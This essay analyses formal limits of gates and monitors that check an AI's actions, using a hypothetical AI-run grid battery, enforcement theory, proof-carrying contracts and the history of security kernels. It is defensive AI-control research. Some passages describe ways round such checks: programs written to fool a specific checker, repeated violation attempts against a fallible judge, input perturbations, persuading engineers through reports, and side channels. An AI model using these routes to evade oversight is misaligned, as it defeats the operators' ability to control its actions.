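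Schneider derived three conditions from this. The policy must judge each run by itself, since the monitor sees only one. If a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too, because the program might stop at that point and the monitor cannot count on a later repair. Every run that breaks the policy must do so after finitely many steps, or the monitor could never intervene. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that any violation is evident from some finite initial part of the run. A gatekeeper's safety specification need not be a safety property in this sense.

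"No order exceeds 50 megawatts" is a safety property, but "the battery eventually recharges" is not, because any record without a recharge could still be followed by one. Adding a twelve-hour deadline makes it a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider's example was a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, the battery's cells may keep warming while the gate refuses every order. Keeping a temperature limit requires something that can act, such as a cooling system or the backup controller in Dalrymple's simplex architecture.

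A bound such as "the probability of a fire is below one in ten thousand" fails Schneider's first condition, because a single run either contains a fire or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals the probability. A gatekeeper can use its world model to reason about the runs it cannot see. Schneider excluded theorem provers from his class of enforcement mechanisms because information about other possible runs gives a mechanism extra power, though he left open how much. The gatekeeper can use that power to replace the bound with a rule that no order takes effect without an accepted certificate. A monitor can enforce this rule because any breach shows immediately. Schneider's theorem therefore does not rule out a gatekeeper, but the step from the enforceable rule to the bound on fires depends entirely on the world model.

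### Computing a verdict and holding actions back

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that some policies in Schneider's class have no monitor, because a monitor has to compute its verdict before the next step happens. One example is a rule that forbids a program to print the text of any program that runs forever. The violation is complete as soon as the text appears, but no algorithm can recognise every such text.

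They also considered checks that accept or reject a whole program before it runs, as ARIA's original workflow would have done with an AI. Such a check can enforce exactly those policies for which some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. A gatekeeper's task is easier, because it may refuse a safe program when nobody finds a proof that it is safe.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a monitor can enforce when it can do more than stop a program. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever the monitor lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that runs that already obey the policy keep their meaning. A monitor that can only halt the program achieves both only for safety properties. An edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert them later, achieves both for some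 further policies. For instance, it can ensure that every payment eventually has a confirmation by holding each payment back until the confirmation arrives. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites the result that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the patterns that finite-state machines recognise.

Ligatti and colleagues also found exactly one computable safety property that no monitor can enforce: the policy that every run violates, including the run in which nothing happens. A gatekeeper is in the same position whenever every possible order, including the order to idle, breaks the specification.

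### Programs that no rulebook certifies

An AI may hand over a whole program, such as a controller that will run the battery for a month, instead of a single order. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines a gate that must judge such programs from their code. The program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. The gate is given this rule, can read everything and has unlimited time.

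Pérez-Acle defines a checkable rulebook as a finite text $R$ with a verifier $V$ that always halts. The rulebook approves a program $p$ if some certificate $c$ exists for which $V(R,p,c)=1$. Finding a certificate may take forever, but checking one always finishes, and a gatekeeper divides the work between its prover and checker in the same way. He proves that no such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe one.

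The proof depends on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For any program $M$, one can build a new program that runs $M$ and opens the safe if $M$ halts. Pérez-Acle credits this "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ never halts. Suppose a rulebook approved exactly the safe programs. One could then find out whether $M$ halts by running it while searching through all possible certificates for the new program. If $M$ halts, the run will show it, and if $M$ never halts, the search will eventually find a certificate. This procedure would tell, for every program, whether it halts, contradicting Turing's result.

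One of his example programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. A proof of the conjecture would supply the missing certificate, so better provers enlarge the set of programs a gate can admit, but no prover can make a sound rulebook cover every safe program.

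If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, the gate can at least confirm every unsafe program by running it until it does so. Two other rules are harder to enforce. One requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it receives, and the other requires the program to eventually answer every request. For either rule, no rulebook can list exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violators. Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a kind of visible behaviour only when a finite record is enough to establish it. He therefore advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts.

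He also bounds the length of the shortest safe program that a sound rulebook omits. For any sound rulebook, there is a program $q$ that searches for a certificate with which the rulebook approves $q$ itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved $q$, then $q$ would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never approves $q$. The search never ends and the safe stays shut, so $q$ is a safe program that the rulebook omits. Since $q$ consists of the verifier and a fixed wrapper, a rulebook whose verifier has $n$ bits omits a safe program of $n$ bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added roughly 940 characters each time. An engineer could add $q$ to the rulebook by hand, but the enlarged rulebook would omit another safe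 program built the same way.

In each of these cases, a sound gate refuses something harmless. The theorem limits how useful such a gate can be, but it is no reason to expect harmful programs to get through.

### What a time limit costs

Real systems limit how long a program may run. If the limit is $T$ steps, the gate can determine whether a program will try to open the safe by running it in a sandbox for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before step $T$, the program has time to do the opposite, so a checker that is always right must take nearly $T$ steps on that program.

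The fact that every real computer is finite does not help much either. A program with $m$ bits of memory can pass through up to $2^m$ states, and the computation needed for an infallible check can also grow exponentially with $m$. Such a checker must also use nearly as much memory as the programs it checks, or more. The proof of these limits assumes a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A proof checker that rejects anything without a valid certificate does not have to meet that requirement, so it can stay small, as the small-trusted-base doctrine requires. It is still uncertain whether the prover can always supply a certificate of reasonable length. If all time-limited programs had short, quickly checkable certificates, so would every problem solvable in exponential time, which would settle an open question in complexity theory.

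### What a gate can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle's positive theorem starts from the observation that a gate doesn't have to classify everything. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs, $O$ the ones that the gate is obliged to admit, and $A$ the ones that it does admit. The gate does its job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Let $O$ be the set of programs the gate must approve and $P$ the set it is permitted to approve. A gate that always reaches a decision exists exactly when there is a decidable set $A$ with $O \subseteq A \subseteq P$. If the gate may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, $A$ need only be semidecidable, meaning that an algorithm eventually confirms every member of $A$ and no other program. When the gate must approve every permitted program, $O = P$ and the impossibility result applies again.

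Some working systems exploit this gap. Linux's eBPF verifier admits an extension to the operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones. For the battery, the operators could prove that a controller template with adjustable limits is safe for every setting within a stated range, then have the gate accept only controllers that follow that template within that range. The AI would have less freedom, but perhaps enough to earn most of the money.

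How many safe programs a simple list rejects depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible list, which admits only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere, on systems small enough to classify exactly. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three internal states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. This loss comes from the crudeness of the list, since safety is decidable for finite systems, and a cleverer list might do much better.

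He also tested how often a gate makes errors on ordinary programs when it only runs them for a while. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length but 30.2 percent at the longest. Among all 2.2 million programs, a 64-step test missed two unsafe ones, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For the secrecy rule, longer tests did not remove every error. At the longest lengths, they still rejected about 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, because these published the same endless output at different speeds depending on the secret.

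Difficult cases are thus rare among random programs, but an AI's programs are not random. Pérez-Acle also simulated programs written to defeat a particular gate. At all eight time limits he tried, every gate that answered before the limit was wrong about the program written against it. The random sample is therefore better evidence about a clumsy AI than about one that searches for the gate's mistakes.

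### Tool calls that nobody can take back

Many AI agents act through tool calls, such as sending an email or transferring money, and a gate may have to decide on each call before it happens. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) imagines an assistant with three rules. It must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient, never transfer more than a set amount to anyone in a day, and never send anything after the user revokes its access.

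Ray begins with a gate whose yes-or-no facts are exact, such as whether an email contains personal information. Such a gate can enforce a policy without interfering with compliant runs (transparency) exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can track which histories remain acceptable. If both conditions hold, the gate enforces the policy by refusing only the calls that would make the history unacceptable. If the policy is not a safety property, there is some forbidden endless run whose every beginning could still turn into a permitted run. Transparency requires the gate to allow each step of that run, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

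An edit automaton could delay a payment until its confirmation arrived, but delay doesn't help Ray's gate, which must decide before the irreversible call. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot retract the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

The language of the rules also affects whether anyone can analyze them. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters, raising and lowering them and testing whether they are zero, no algorithm can determine for every rule set whether it ever forbids anything. If the counters only rise, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a few further restrictions hold, an algorithm can always determine this. This weaker language can still express spending caps and revoked access. A designer who wants to meet Anderson's third requirement has a good reason to choose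 it.

In practice, a fallible judge often decides whether an email contains personal information. Ray uses a classical result of statistics to show that, for any given information about a call, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked calls. Adding more judges that read the same information cannot improve on it. The chance of missing a violation also grows with the number of attempts. If an agent attempts a violation at each of 100 steps, and the judge independently misses each with a probability of 1 percent, the chance at least one gets through is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent.

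Designers can calibrate the judge on known violations to keep the risk over $H$ steps below $\delta$, provided later violations resemble those examples. With too few examples, the only setting that meets this limit may be one that blocks everything. An attacker can also change the judge's input text without changing the action. If this raises the chance of a miss by up to $\eta$ per step, the guaranteed limit rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + H\eta$. Over 100 steps, an $\eta$ of 1 percent adds 100 percentage points to the limit, so it no longer guarantees anything.

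A refusal may also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems in which the judge performs equally well and the agents behave identically until they are blocked. After a first refusal, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second system therefore needs more interventions to stay safe, but the two are indistinguishable in ungated runs, however much data is collected. If the gate has exact facts, the agent's reaction affects only usefulness, because the gate refuses every violation. If the judge is fallible, each new attempt is another chance for it to miss a violation, so estimating the overall risk requires a model of how the agent reacts to the gate.

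### When an action does more than the gate checked

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has accurate information about a call's effects. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes this assumption explicit for agents that acquire new tools, memories and skills after a user authorises them. Suppose a coding agent is authorised to run tests on the user's machine, and later replaces its local test routine with one that sends results to a remote service. The call may look the same and still pass through the gate, but it now has an effect that nobody approved.

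Their condition for ruling this out is that the effects an action really has must lie within the effects that the gate checked. The full chain is

$$\text{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B.$$

Here $\text{Eff}(S,a)$ is the set of effects that action $a$ actually has when the agent and its surroundings are in state $S$, and $\text{Req}(a)$ is the set of effects that the gate verified. $P_t$ is the authority active at time $t$, and $B$ is a ceiling that the user fixed in advance. Suppose the chain holds for every action, every protected effect passes through the gate, no delegated authority exceeds a ceiling, and the agent cannot alter the gate. Then no change in the agent can produce an effect beyond what some user allowed. The gate may activate more of $B$ in response to the agent's good record, but that record can never raise $B$ itself.

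The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the first inclusion. In these terms, "always invoked" requires a gate on every call and also requires someone to establish that the call has no effects beyond those requested. The second requirement was the smaller problem in 1972, because on working hardware an instruction to write to one block of memory wrote only there. An order to discharge a battery also heats cells and shifts the load on nearby lines, so its requested effects are complete only if the world model is complete.

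### From the record to the world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) sets out the remaining assumptions in the most detail. In its design, an agent must attach a proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before making the call. The proof must show that, from every compliant state consistent with what the agent can see, the agreed limits hold in every state the tool's model allows during the call. The model must also allow at least one state. Otherwise a call the model did not cover would pass automatically, because the limits hold trivially when there are no states to check.

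The Airlock works from a recorded state $s$, such as readings and account balances, but the parties care about the world $w$. The relation $\rho(w,s)$ holds when the record correctly describes the world. The guarantee that the world stays safe whatever the agent does depends on seven assumptions, which the table applies to the battery.

| Assumption | Requirement | A failure at the battery |
|---|---|---|
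| Sound checking | Accepted proofs establish what they claim | The checker accepts a false proof |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every recorded state that can occur | A recorded temperature jumps further than the model allows |
| Start and control | The system starts within its limits, and the gate's own actions keep it there | The fallback routine drains the reserve |
| Execution integrity | The order that runs is the one the gate checked, within its time window | Software changes the order after the check |
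| Fidelity | The record keeps describing the world correctly | A sensor drifts |
| Adequacy | Any world that a compliant record correctly describes is safe | The limits leave out toxic smoke |
| Isolation | The agent affects the system only through checked calls | The agent can also log in to the cooling system |

The proof proceeds one operation at a time. If the system is within its limits and the record is correct, then an accepted proof and the coverage assumption keep it within its limits, and fidelity keeps the record correct. Adequacy then carries the result over to the world:

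$$\rho(w,s) \land C(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(w),$$

where $C(s)$ means that the recorded state obeys the limits.

Isolation means the agent can influence anything only through checked calls, so engineers can establish coverage and fidelity once and rely on them for any agent, even a hostile one. This preserves the main attraction of the small-trusted-base doctrine. But the theorem takes each assumption as true, so it doesn't provide the failure probabilities that an error budget needs.

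Some limits also call for judgement. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI under a contract that allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt gives the ratings, and both parties agree in advance to treat them as the truth, so within the theorem its ratings are correct by definition. If the model overrates a dreadful hotel, the family can still end up staying there, and the mistake counts as a failure of adequacy.

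### Information after someone has read it

In 1973, Butler Lampson described another difficulty, which he called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that the program will not pass the data on. A reference monitor can stop the program from writing to forbidden files. But the program could still leak the data using only accesses that the monitor is right to allow. It could encode the data in the bill it sends to its owner, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program can measure the pattern.

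Schneider gives a mathematical reason why no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on information flow. Suppose a program publishes "No change to the budget". Whether this reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, but the monitor sees only the actual run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages after the program has read the secret file, but this also blocks many harmless messages. Zhang and Zhang exclude side channels and information flow from their guarantee.

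Once a person reads the output, the gate has even less control. Suppose the battery's AI is allowed to send its operators a daily report. The gate can check who receives the report and which files the AI read to write it. But if the report persuades an engineer that a temperature limit is too cautious, the engineer may raise the limit using valid permissions. Every access was authorised, yet the AI has changed the battery's behaviour through someone the gate does not constrain.

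A gatekeeper could include the engineer who reads a report in its world model, with an over-approximation of everything the engineer might do afterward. Since people can do almost anything after reading a report, the gatekeeper would probably block every one. Ciliberto and colleagues use a simpler rule in their basic example of a document-sending tool, where the proof need only show that this document may go to this recipient. For communication, their gate then checks an access list much like the one in Anderson's table. This can protect a passport number quite well, but it does not limit what readers do with what they learn.

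### Gates for a limited job

None of these theorems rules out a useful gate for a limited job. Pérez-Acle's impossibility result applies when an AI submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on their running time. An order to discharge 40 megawatts for five minutes is just a few numbers, and a gate may be able to calculate its consequences in a suitable model without having to solve an undecidable problem. His lower bound on checking time is for an infallible checker given the worst program. It does not determine how long a cautious checker needs on average, or how often it would refuse something the operators wanted.

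A gate that omits a program may still admit another that does the same task. The omitted program $q$ searches forever and never does anything visible, so an idle program, which a gate can easily certify, would serve just as well. An AI can likewise submit for approval a simpler program with the same effects and an easier proof. That program may be slower or less profitable, and some tasks may have no provable version at all. Pérez-Acle suggests taking one real application, defining precisely which programs the gate must admit, and asking whether a checkable set can contain all of them and nothing forbidden. For the battery, the operators would first have to decide which controllers are essential.

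## How early security kernels fared

Engineers almost immediately began building the security kernels that Anderson's panel had asked for, and by 1981 they had tried this on several kinds of computer. Their task was easier than a gatekeeper designer's, because their rules covered only the users, files and devices of one machine. Even so, security in the most ambitious systems also depended on components outside the kernel.

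### Five kernels

The Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started with a small prototype kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. The kernel followed a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had derived from the military's rules for classified documents. Under the model, a program may not read a file classified above the program's own level or write to a file classified below that level. The second rule, which security engineers call the star property, prevents a program that has read secrets from copying them to a place where uncleared users would find them.

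Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had planned for security since 1965, was a much larger system. In 1974 two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how they had broken into it and concluded that it needed restructuring around a verifiable kernel before anyone used it in an open environment. The programs that could compromise its security contained about 54,000 lines, written by perhaps a hundred or more programmers. MIT, Honeywell, MITRE and the Air Force worked together on a kernel design until August 1976, when the Air Force ordered the work to stop. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) describe the project as successful up to that point and inexpensive by Defense Department standards, and they give no technical reason for the order. They are not neutral witnesses, since Schell had commissioned Anderson's study (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997,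 *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

Three other projects tried to keep existing software running. KVM/370 added a kernel to IBM's VM/370, which gives each user a simulated computer. KSOS, the Kernelized Secure Operating System, aimed to run UNIX programs on a PDP-11/70. Honeywell's SCOMP, or Secure Communications Processor, had a similar aim but used a minicomputer with extra security hardware. *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) surveyed all five projects for the US Naval Research Laboratory.

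| Project | Verification | Speed and status in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE kernel | Formal specification, verification by hand | Demonstration only |
| Multics kernel | Partial specification, no verification | Never built |
| KVM/370 | Top-level specification, with an interactive theorem prover | About half the speed of ordinary VM/370, unfinished |
| KSOS | Top-level specification, with tools from the research institute SRI | Too slow for operational use |
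| SCOMP | Top-level specification, with SRI's and Honeywell's tools | Unfinished |

The designers of KSOS aimed for about half the speed of ordinary UNIX on the same machine, but the system fell far short. User programs ran on a UNIX emulator, which ran on the kernel, so a request could pass through two layers of software instead of one. Landwehr found that this three-layer design had not yet produced a system efficient enough for practical use. The kernel that seemed to him closest to a useful product had no emulator, because its designers had tailored it to a single communications application that ran directly on it.

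The hardware partly determined what a kernel had to contain. On a PDP-11, a disk or network device can write straight into memory, bypassing the circuits that confine programs. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) explains that every program controlling such a device therefore had to be trusted and sit inside the kernel. Honeywell's modified machine treated a device's memory accesses like any others, so SCOMP's kernel could leave those programs out. A current limiter on a battery might similarly help a gatekeeper by making some orders harmless without any proof about them.

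The verifiers of KVM/370, KSOS and SCOMP worked on the top-level specification, an abstract description of what the kernel does. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) reports that the KSOS developers produced only "illustrative" proofs that the code matched this specification. Walker ranked errors in the specification and in the program text as the two greatest risks to such a system, and considered a verified compiler beyond the state of the art. Anderson's panel had wanted a demonstration that the finished system corresponded to its model, but nobody produced one for KSOS.

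Landwehr asked thirteen questions about each project, including its sponsor, languages, proofs and performance, but none about the kernel's size. Walker restated the 1972 requirements as completeness, isolation and correctness. He added that designers took great care to keep kernels small as a means of proving correctness, but he gave no figure for their size.

### Why some programs had to break the rule

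Printing was the simplest job that could not obey the kernel's general rule. A program called a spooler queues files for printing and deletes each one afterwards. It has to read files of every classification, so it must run at the highest level.

If the queued files also carried the highest classification, a user with a lower clearance couldn't look at her own file in the queue, even to find out whether it had printed. Designers therefore classified each queued file at its owner's level. The spooler could still read all of them, because the model lets a program read files below its level. But it couldn't delete those files, because deleting a file counts as writing to it, and the star property forbids a program from writing to files below its level. Printed files would pile up until somebody removed them by other means.

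The rule serves a purpose even here, because a malicious spooler could signal secrets to a less cleared user by deleting some files promptly and others late. But the printing service was unusable under the rule, so designers usually exempted the spooler. A program with such an exemption is called a trusted process.

Restoring a file from backup causes the same trouble. The backup program must run at the highest security level to copy everything, so restoring an unclassified file means writing down to a lower level. KSOS exempted its backup and restore programs, its print spoolers and part of its network software from the rule against writing down.

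Other systems were built to allow a flow that the kernel forbade. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up went through freely, but a human Security Watch Officer reviewed each message going down and decided whether to release it. The Guard used the KSOS kernel, which allowed information to flow only upward, so trusted processes had to carry every downward message. Rushby quotes Landwehr's observation that verifying these processes "consumed far more resources than originally planned".

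Under Anderson's rule about exemptions, each of these programs belonged to the trusted base. The kernel stayed small, but anyone certifying the system now also had to examine the spooler, the backup software and the Guard's message handlers. Landwehr's tables list trusted processes in KVM/370, KSOS and SCOMP, so the problem was not due to one team's poor design.

### Rushby's separation kernel

John Rushby argued that there was no real justification for calling such systems verified. The kernel proof showed that ordinary programs obeyed the rule, but security also depended on trusted processes, which were allowed to break it. There was no theory of what those processes had to satisfy. Rushby wrote, "We do not know what it is that we have to prove!" Bell and LaPadula's final model included trusted processes but no technique for establishing when a process deserved trust.

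He blamed the idea that one kernel should enforce one rule on everything. A secure print spooler, for example, must print the right classification on each job's header page and must never mix one user's pages with another's. These duties are specific to spooling, and no general rule about reading and writing expresses them.

Rushby proposed that designers first imagine a separate computer for each part of the system. Each user has a private machine wired only to a file server and a print server. Nobody has to examine the users' machines, because machines at different levels aren't connected to each other. Each server runs a single program with its own specification. The print server can request a special service from the file server, such as deleting a printed file, and both specifications describe that service.

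The designers can then move all the parts onto one processor. A separation kernel gives each part an environment that the part cannot distinguish from a computer of its own, and provides only the agreed channels between the parts. The kernel contains no policy about classified information, so the servers need no exemption from one.

One of his examples is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. A "red" component handles the readable text, a "black" component handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. Red must also send black some unencrypted routing information, so a second channel bypasses the encryption unit. The software in red is too large to verify and might put secrets on the bypass, so a small program called a censor checks that whatever passes through it looks like routing information. The censor is the only software in the design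 that performs a security task, apart from the kernel if everything shares one processor.

Verifying the kernel means showing that the components have no other channels. Let $X$ be the state of the shared machine, and let $\text{red}(X)$ and $\text{black}(X)$ be the parts of that state that each component can perceive. Whenever the machine performs an operation $f$ for red, two conditions must hold:

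$$\text{red}(f(X)) = f_{\text{red}}(\text{red}(X)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{black}(f(X)) = \text{black}(X).$$

Under the first condition, red sees exactly what it would have seen if it had performed its own operation $f_{\text{red}}$ on a private machine. Under the second, black sees no change. Four other conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

These conditions describe complete isolation, but the components need some channels. Rushby solved this by "cutting" each permitted channel on paper. If red writes to a shared object and black reads it, the verifier replaces the object with two unconnected ones. If the components are then completely isolated, the cut channel was the only one.

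Information flow analysis, the usual method at the time, failed even on a simple case. When the processor switches from the red component to the black one, the kernel must save red's working values and load black's. The analysis tracked only which component each variable belonged to, not its value, so it flagged this harmless exchange as a violation.

A British defence laboratory had already built a separation kernel, called SUE, for a PDP-11/34. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory including its data, or roughly 10 kilobytes. It was small largely because its designers had left out features. Each component had a fixed region of memory, and devices could not write directly into memory. SUE also did no scheduling, so a component kept the processor until it gave it up, and a faulty one could freeze the rest. Rushby classed this as a reliability problem because the whole machine served one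 function. In a battery controller, it would be a safety problem if the cells kept warming while the controller was frozen.

Rushby expected sceptics to object that the servers interact and are hard to analyse separately. He answered that the same interactions exist in a system with a conventional kernel, where they are harder to see. Rushby and Randell (1983) stressed that the difficulties counted only against using a kernel as the sole security mechanism in a general-purpose system. A separation kernel is not sufficient by itself either, because somebody still has to verify the file server, although they now know what to prove about it.

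A gatekeeper could use the same arrangement, with the AI replacing red and the gate replacing the censor. Ciliberto and colleagues have to assume that the AI affects the world only through checked calls, and the separation kernel, or a descendant such as seL4, would help to ensure this. But the censor only had to recognise the format of routing information, not predict consequences, and even then it reduced the leak to an acceptable level without closing it.

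### Missing checks in Linux

Linux took a different approach to the requirement that the check always run. In the Linux Security Modules framework, developers insert calls, or hooks, before sensitive operations throughout the kernel's source code. At each hook, a module that the administrator selects allows or denies the operation. The module can be small, but an operation can go unchecked if any path to it through the very large kernel lacks a hook.

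Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for code paths that lacked an authorization check. They chose twelve kinds of sensitive object, including files, sockets and shared memory. Their scripts labelled each object "unchecked" where a function first declared it, and changed the label to "checked" after a hook had approved it. Functions that operated on these objects had to receive checked ones. CQUAL, an analysis program, then reported each path on which an unchecked object could reach such a function.

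In four subsystems of Linux 2.4.9, it produced 524 reports. Most were false alarms, often in functions that only initialised an object or counted its users. After the researchers excluded the functions they judged safe, 126 reports remained. The researchers showed that at least one of the flaws was exploitable.

This flaw was in file locking. A program refers to an open file by a number. When it asked for a lock, the kernel looked up the file and the hook approved it. The kernel then passed on the number instead of the file, and looked the file up again before locking it. Between the two lookups, another thread of the same program could make the number refer to a different file. So an attacker could get approval for his own file and then lock one that he had permission only to read. The login program locks a file that every user can read, so an attacker might have been able to interfere with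 logins. Linux without the new framework was safe because its own validation came after the second lookup. The developers fixed the flaw in later releases.

In this case the check ran every time, as Anderson required, but on the wrong file. A gate would have the same weakness if it approved an order by its reference number and the battery's controller later fetched the order again.

Other reports concerned which operations needed a check at all. A program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading it after an administrator changed the permissions, because the kernel fetched further pages without calling a hook. The framework's developers regarded a check on every read as optional and documented the inconsistency. The kernel also wrote out the memory of crashed programs without the checks that a user's own writes would trigger.

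Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find so few exploitable errors, and not all of the 524 reports were security holes. But their method could also miss errors. It ignored global variables, which made up less than two percent of the sensitive objects, and it could wrongly treat an object as checked when the code had extracted it from another data structure. The problem has grown since then. In *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe hundreds of permission checks among millions of lines of code, and consider them hard for developers to verify at that scale.

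### When the policy outgrows the mechanism

Karger and Schell used SELinux, a National Security Agency module for this framework, to show how much systems had grown since their attack on Multics. In 1973, the innermost part of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes of code and fixed data, which people then considered very large. SELinux and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, 2.8 times as much, not counting the Linux kernel underneath.

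They call these numbers "quite inexact" and offer them as a warning about complexity. Bytes are also a crude measure of how hard something is to examine, since a long table of similar rules may be easier to read than a short, intricate program. The comparison is still useful because it includes the policy, which nobody counted in 1972. With SELinux, the rules had grown large enough to worry two experienced security engineers.

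### Trusted processes and world models

A world model is much like a trusted process. Each sits outside the small part that engineers hope to verify, and the system can do little useful work without it. A gate cannot judge the risk of fire without a world model, just as a multilevel system cannot offer a decent printing service without an exempt spooler. Rushby's complaint also applies to world models, because people can agree that a model must be adequate for a battery without agreeing on what would establish that. The Guard's history suggests that most of the verification budget may go to the parts outside the kernel.

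A trusted process and a world model fail differently. A trusted process is a program with a privilege. If the spooler misuses its privilege, secrets may leak, but the kernel still applies its rule correctly to every other program. A world model has no privileges and takes no actions, but the gate relies on it for every order, so one wrong figure for how fast the cells warm can invalidate many approvals at once.

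A spooler and a world model also differ in what would count as verification. Everything a spooler has to do happens inside the computer, so engineers can specify its functions and prove that the code performs them. A proof about a world model's code would not establish whether the battery behaves as the model predicts.

Rushby's remedy therefore applies only in part to world models. He could isolate the spooler because he controlled the wires connecting it to other components, but battery cells exchange heat even if a diagram shows no connection between them. Designers can examine parts of a world model separately only where they have evidence that the corresponding physical parts barely interact. A fire wall between two battery rooms might provide such evidence.

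The Guard's watch officer is a closer parallel than the spooler. Before releasing a message, he had to judge what it would reveal to its readers, which required knowledge of the world. The software could ensure that no message was released without his approval, but not that he approved the right ones.

### Money, markets and what they leave unexplained

Few of these projects ended because someone had shown that a kernel could not work. An order from above stopped the Multics kernel. KSOS was too slow, but some observers blamed the PDP-11 hardware. SCOMP later earned the first A1 rating, the highest in the Orange Book. Perrine writes in an article on KSOS for the magazine *;login:* that experience with Multics, SCOMP and KSOS substantially influenced the book. Karger and Schell point to a later A1 kernel, GEMSOS, which managed the security of private networks on the open internet. They also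 cite a kernel for Digital's VAX computers that was designed to meet A1 and kept good compatibility with existing software.

High assurance was expensive, though. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency guessed that a properly designed monitor would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. In *TCSEC*, a talk about a later system called LOCK, Smith (2013) puts the work on LOCK's trusted base at 211,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work for one person. The team finished its proofs and shipped a product but never completed the A1 evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the effort with a more portable version.

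*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how government policy meanwhile shifted from paying for secure systems to evaluating commercial ones. This made vendors' view of the market more important. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later secure workstation project, describes government demand as far too small to influence successful vendors. According to Karger and Schell, vendors claimed customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said no mainstream vendor had ever offered it.

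A project's cancellation is therefore weak evidence against its design, but completion isn't strong evidence that a system was secure. Landwehr knew of no serious penetration attempt that had failed, but he found little information about attacks on the systems in his survey and no useful measure for comparing their security.

Money and markets had much less to do with the exemptions. Even with a faster computer and an unlimited budget, the KSOS team would still have needed a spooler that could delete other people's files, because printing conflicted with the kernel's rule.

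## Machine-checked systems: how large the trusted part is and where bugs were found

The kernel builders of the 1970s mostly proved properties of abstract specifications and relied on testing for the code. Later engineers proved properties of the code itself, with a computer checking each step. They published line counts for the code they had to trust, and other people looked for bugs in the verified systems. No gatekeeper has a comparable record yet, so these systems provide the best available evidence of how large a trusted base is and where it fails.

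### A program that arrives with its proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* divides labour between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker, as *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) did earlier for a computer that has to run a stranger's program. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's software computes a logical formula from the program, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. If the supplied proof establishes the formula, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

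Necula's worked example was a short machine-code routine that sums a list of numbers. The policy required it to read only valid memory addresses and to return an integer. The verification condition had two parts. The first was that certain facts about the registers hold when the loop starts. The second was that each pass through the loop preserves those facts, and that they guarantee an integer at the end.

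A receiver who checks a proof attached to a program does not need to trust the supplier. Most tampering makes the check fail, and any altered program that still passes is also safe. A digital signature shows who wrote a program, but even a trusted author can make a mistake.

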